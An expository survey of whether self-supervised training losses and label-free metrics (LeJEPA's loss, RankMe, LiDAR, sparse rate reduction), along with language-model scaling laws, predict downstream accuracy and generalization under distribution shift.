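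The loss ranks four of the five networks one place too high or too low, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation is calculated from pairs of networks instead. The loss orders eight of the ten pairs correctly and two wrongly, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Kendall's correlation is lower than Spearman's on the same data, so we can't compare the two directly.

Both figures use the order of the accuracies, not their values, so they would be the same if D had scored 30% and E 31%. A high correlation can also come mostly from failed runs. Suppose half of 100 runs failed and had high losses, but within each half the loss didn't predict which runs were more accurate. Spearman's correlation would still be about 0.75, although the loss couldn't help a developer choose among the good runs.

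### LeJEPA's loss across training runs

Balestriero and LeCun compared LeJEPA's training loss with linear-probe accuracy over runs that differed in learning rate, weight decay, number of passes through the data and λ, the weight on the Gaussian penalty SIGReg. Lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of about −0.85, and the correlation was similar across several datasets and architectures. When they plotted the alignment part of the loss against the SIGReg part, runs of equal accuracy lay roughly along straight lines, which helps explain why a weighted sum of the two parts predicts accuracy.

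The correlation rose to nearly 0.99 when they divided the loss by λ^0.4. Some correction is needed because λ changes the loss even if the network stays the same. To see this, suppose the alignment part is always 0.2 and the SIGReg part is always 4, so the loss is 0.2(1 − λ) + 4λ. These two values are invented, but the accuracies in the last column come from Balestriero and LeCun's ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet-100 with eight views per photograph:

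| λ | Loss | Loss divided by λ^0.4 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 3.23 | 76.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.50 | 83.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.29 | 84.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 1.46 | 83.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.77 | 77.7% |

The plain loss would rank the smallest λ best, though it gave the worst network. The rescaled loss ranks all five correctly, but because the invented network never changes, this ranking depends on λ alone. Other invented values would fit the correct order less closely, and in real training both parts of the loss depend on λ. Still, some of the improvement from 0.85 to 0.99 may come from a formula that favours moderate values of λ, rather than from information in the loss about the network.

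Balestriero and LeCun found the exponent 0.4 by trying a range of values on the same runs that gave the 0.99, so that figure measures how well a fitted rule describes those runs, not how well it forecasts new ones. Overfitting is less of a concern because one exponent worked for several datasets and models, but the unfitted 0.85 is the safer guide to what a developer could expect.

Das and Chaudhari point out that accuracy in this experiment varied by up to 7.7 percentage points with λ. Between 0.01 and 0.1 it varied by less than one point, so a developer who starts at the recommended 0.05 loses little accuracy. But the best value rose with the number of views, from 0.01 with two views to 0.02 with four and 0.05 with eight.

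All these accuracies are for images like those in training, so the correlation doesn't cover distribution shift.

### Measures that work with other objectives

Developers can also measure a representation without having trained the network to optimize that measurement. *RankMe* (2022) proposes an effective number of dimensions, computed from the singular values σᵢ of the matrix of embeddings, which measure how far the embeddings extend in each direction:

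$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Two equal singular values give a score of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give 1.75. A low score is a sign of collapse, but a high score is harder to interpret because a direction counts equally whether it represents the animal or noise.

In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to discount the noise. Their measure divides the variation between photographs by the variation between altered views of one photograph, then computes an effective number of dimensions from the result. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 between photographs, but variances of 0.1 and 1 between views of the same photograph. RankMe is about 2, while LiDAR is about 1.4 because the second coordinate is a poor guide to which photograph the network received.

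Thilak and colleagues tested both measures on I-JEPA, a joint-embedding method that predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image and has no target for the overall shape of the embeddings. These are the Kendall correlations with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet:

| Setting varied | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Weight decay | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
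| Size of the parts to predict | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Size of the visible part | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| All of these runs together | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| All settings drawn at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

LiDAR did best when the researchers varied one setting at a time. When they drew all the settings at random, RankMe did slightly better than LiDAR if computed on images altered as in training. The result also depended on which part of I-JEPA they measured. In the runs that varied the size of the image regions to predict, LiDAR's correlation was 0.79 for the network itself and 0.29 for its slowly updated copy.

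For normally distributed data, a Kendall correlation of 0.82 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.95. LiDAR therefore ranked these I-JEPA networks at least as well as the plain loss ranked LeJEPA networks. The comparison isn't controlled because the two sets of runs were different, but it shows that accurate rankings don't require training on an explicit target for the distribution of embeddings.

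Even a fairly high correlation can lead to a bad choice. Among the networks trained with different learning rates, the one with the highest RankMe score was 56.8% accurate, and the most accurate one reached 70.6%.

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared seven such measures, including RankMe but not LiDAR, on 260 vision models and six datasets. Intrinsic dimensionality was the most reliable. It uses the distances between neighbouring embeddings to estimate how many independent ways the embeddings vary. But every measure's reliability depended on the type of architecture and the training objective. Another measure, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, seemed to predict linear-probe accuracy, but the relationship vanished when they classified images by their nearest neighbours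 instead. The ratio had apparently predicted how well one way of fitting the probe would work, rather than how good the representation was.

### A falling loss within one training run

A number that ranks finished networks may not show when a single network is getting worse. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested this by training small LeJEPA encoders on artificial images generated from three known variables, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. Because the variables were known, Kakati could measure how much each encoder had learned at every stage by fitting a linear readout and computing its average R² on new images.

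In nine of ten runs with the default settings, R² rose, fell sharply and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Kakati tracked eleven signals that need no labels, and after the decline began, eight looked better in the declining runs than in comparable runs without a decline. The checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the lowest loss always came from the start of the decline or later. Choosing it typically lost 0.21 in R², the same as keeping the final checkpoint. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes did little better. Even the best combinations of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised a timely alarm in only 9 of 26 declines.

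This doesn't contradict the correlation across runs, because researchers can use a loss to pick the better of two training configurations even if it doesn't reveal a decline in performance within each. The experiment also used two views, small encoders and a lower SIGReg weight than Balestriero and LeCun recommend. With the recommended weight, performance declined in three of ten runs. Kakati leaves open how common the problem is with ordinary photographs and the full method.

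The conditions for the decline fit the theory of LeJEPA in one respect. Both views of an image had exactly the same three variables, which corresponds to a view correlation of ρ = 1 in Klindt and colleagues' theorem. A curved function of a variable then agrees between views as well as a linear one, so the objective doesn't favor the linear one. When Kakati made the shape variables differ somewhat between views, no run declined. But the theorem concerns only the optimum, so it doesn't explain why encoders lost what they had already learned.

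A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, didn't decline in any of ten runs on the same images. So on this dataset, the method without a target for the shape of its embeddings kept what it had learned more reliably. A contrastive network failed to learn from these images at all, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive training has the same weakness.

### Sparse rate reduction and the generalization gap

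For the coding-rate methods, the evidence comes from 64 CRATE-type networks that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of two batch sizes, two learning rates, two widths, two dropout settings (which control how many connections training randomly switches off) and four versions of the CRATE layer. They trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. Because the final training losses were nearly equal, they couldn't be used to rank the networks, but the sparse rate reduction of the networks' internal vectors still could.

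Hu and colleagues averaged sparse rate reduction over the layers, with its sign reversed so that lower was better, and compared it with the generalization gap, the validation loss minus the training loss. For the networks of width 384, the Kendall correlation was 0.445. The next best measure, at 0.415, was the inverse margin, which is high when a network scores the right label only slightly above the others. These correlations mean that sparse rate reduction put about 72% of pairs of networks in the right order, and the inverse margin about 71%.

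These two figures cover only one width, so they come from 32 networks rather than 64. Hu and colleagues presented this width first because the correlations were clearer there. With 32 networks, even an unrelated measure would typically have a correlation about 0.12 above or below zero, so a lead of 0.03 means little. At width 768, sparse rate reduction had a correlation of 0.407 and the inverse margin only 0.173, but a measure of how flat the loss is around the trained weights had 0.337.

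Much of the success at width 384 came from distinguishing the four versions of the layer, where the correlation was 0.714. Among networks that differed in batch size, the correlation was −0.067. Sparse rate reduction is therefore a moderately useful predictor within the CRATE family. Hu and colleagues note that it isn't properly defined for standard transformers, which use separate matrices for queries, keys and values. The result also doesn't cover distribution shift, because the generalization gap was measured on new images from CIFAR-10.

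### Next-token loss and benchmark scores

Developers of language models often need a forecast before they train the model. They fit a scaling law, such as

$$L=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

to small models, where p is the number of weights, d is the amount of training text and the other symbols are constants to be estimated. If ι were 0.5, a model with four times as many weights would have half as large a second term.

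In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted such laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. The fitted law was accurate when they used 256 training configurations per size, but no law was visible with 4 or 16. Next-token loss is therefore predictable, but only after a much wider search for good settings than most researchers run.

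Forecasting benchmark scores from the loss is harder. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that a linear scaling law fit closely in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

The forecasts improve if researchers predict the loss on each benchmark's correct answers instead of the percentage of questions a model gets right. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that a simple curve related the loss on general text to the loss on tests of common sense and school science. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, barely moved it, and model size and optimizer settings had little or no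 effect. Two models trained on the same data to a similar loss therefore have closely matched losses on the tests.

A predictable loss doesn't guarantee good performance. A Mamba model never did better than chance on one set of science questions, even though the curve described its loss well. All the models also trained on next-token prediction, so the study can't show whether adding a representation objective would shift the curve.

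Researchers can forecast accuracy more precisely if they use more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its accuracy earlier in training. Over 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. They give an expected score, which is a stronger forecast than a ranking.

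### Equal losses, different performance

Small differences in loss are a weak basis for choosing a model. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight configurations of a 150-million-parameter language model on five benchmarks. The configuration with the lowest loss ranked second in average accuracy. A loss difference of 0.05 corresponded to only one or two percentage points of average accuracy, and scores on individual tasks varied a lot for models of this size. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) also reports cases where loss alone failed to predict downstream performance, although loss fell steadily as models and datasets grew.

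*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) shows that larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and that models generally kept improving on those tasks after their loss had stopped falling. This seems to conflict with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that size hardly matters once the loss is known. A likely reason is that the differences in the 2022 paper were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum, where it has almost no room to vary and so can't reflect further changes in the model. Models trained on broad web text are usually further from that minimum.

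McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT are a more worrying case. They had the same size, the same data and nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but gave different answers on rearranged sentences. Knowing the data and the average score wasn't enough to forecast which rule each copy would use, though it may be enough to forecast performance on a broad benchmark.

### From ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift

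A developer could forecast accuracy in a new setting by combining the relationship between loss and ordinary accuracy with the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, known as "accuracy on the line." Mayilvahanan and colleagues summarize work on image classifiers, including a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues, in which most changes to training, even to the loss function, had little effect on the second relationship. More varied training data did improve accuracy under shift.

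Lee and colleagues' comparison of contrastive and self-matching methods fits this pattern. Their four networks, with and without compression, rank in the same order on ordinary ImageNet as on each of the seven shifted test sets. Someone could have predicted the ranking under shift from the ordinary accuracies alone, without knowing the objectives.

The relationship tends to break down when networks have similar ordinary accuracy, as it did among D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50. It can also reverse when a classifier relies on a spurious feature. Suppose that in training, an animal's shape indicates the right label 80% of the time and the background does so 90% of the time. If the background's relationship to the label is then reversed, a classifier based on shape still scores 80%, but one based on the background, which was more accurate in training, drops from 90% to 10%.

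A loss that predicts ordinary accuracy well can predict accuracy under shift poorly, even if the two accuracies are strongly correlated. If the rank correlation were 0.85 between the loss and ordinary accuracy and 0.9 between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, it could be as low as 0.54 between the loss and accuracy under shift.

### Embedding length as a warning sign

PolarReg lets a developer flag individual images as unfamiliar when their embeddings are shorter than a cut-off chosen before training. Das and Chaudhari measure how well this works with AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image has a shorter embedding than a familiar one.

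For other kinds of images, the score was 0.80 for galaxies, 0.81 for aerial scenes and 0.91 for CT scans. Heavily pixelated ImageNet photographs scored 0.99 and strongly blurred ones 0.76. Halved contrast and slight blur went undetected. The network had learned to ignore changes like these, so failing to detect them may do little harm if the classifier ignores them too.

Suppose the lengths of familiar and unfamiliar embeddings followed bell curves of equal width. With a score of 0.80, a cut-off that flagged 5% of familiar images would then flag only about a third of the galaxies. With the retina images' score of 0.95, it would flag about three quarters of them. AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so these scores don't test whether a cut-off chosen in advance would flag 5% of familiar images.

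Embedding length helped predict errors on familiar images. The linear probe was 76.7% accurate on all ImageNet validation images, but 91.8% accurate on the tenth with the longest embeddings. A hospital could use such a score to decide which cases a person should check if the relationship also held for its own images, but Das and Chaudhari measured it only on ImageNet.

### Better forecasts or easier questions?

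So far, researchers have mostly tested explicit objectives on easier predictions than those attempted with next-token loss. LeJEPA's correlation of 0.85 comes from ranking finished networks of one method on familiar data, and the networks differed in ways that can greatly affect quality, such as the length of training. Language-model researchers have tried to predict the loss of larger models before training them, and scores on tasks that differ from general text. Because these predictions are harder, their lower success rate doesn't show that next-token loss is less informative.

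LeJEPA has a practical advantage over other joint-embedding methods because developers can compare its runs by their training loss. According to Thilak and colleagues, the loss curves of such methods usually give little indication of how training is going, so developers need a separate measure such as LiDAR. Using the loss makes model selection easier, but Kakati's runs show that developers still need to check the representation itself.

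A fairer test would fix the exponent at 0.4 in advance, train new LeJEPA and contrastive networks on the same images with several seeds each, and fit every classifier on familiar data. The researchers would then predict each network's accuracy on shifted data twice, once from its loss and once from its ordinary accuracy. The explicit objective would make generalization more predictable only if the forecasts for LeJEPA had smaller errors than those for the contrastive networks. If adding LeJEPA's loss to a forecast from ordinary accuracy didn't improve it, the loss would be useful mainly because it requires no labels.
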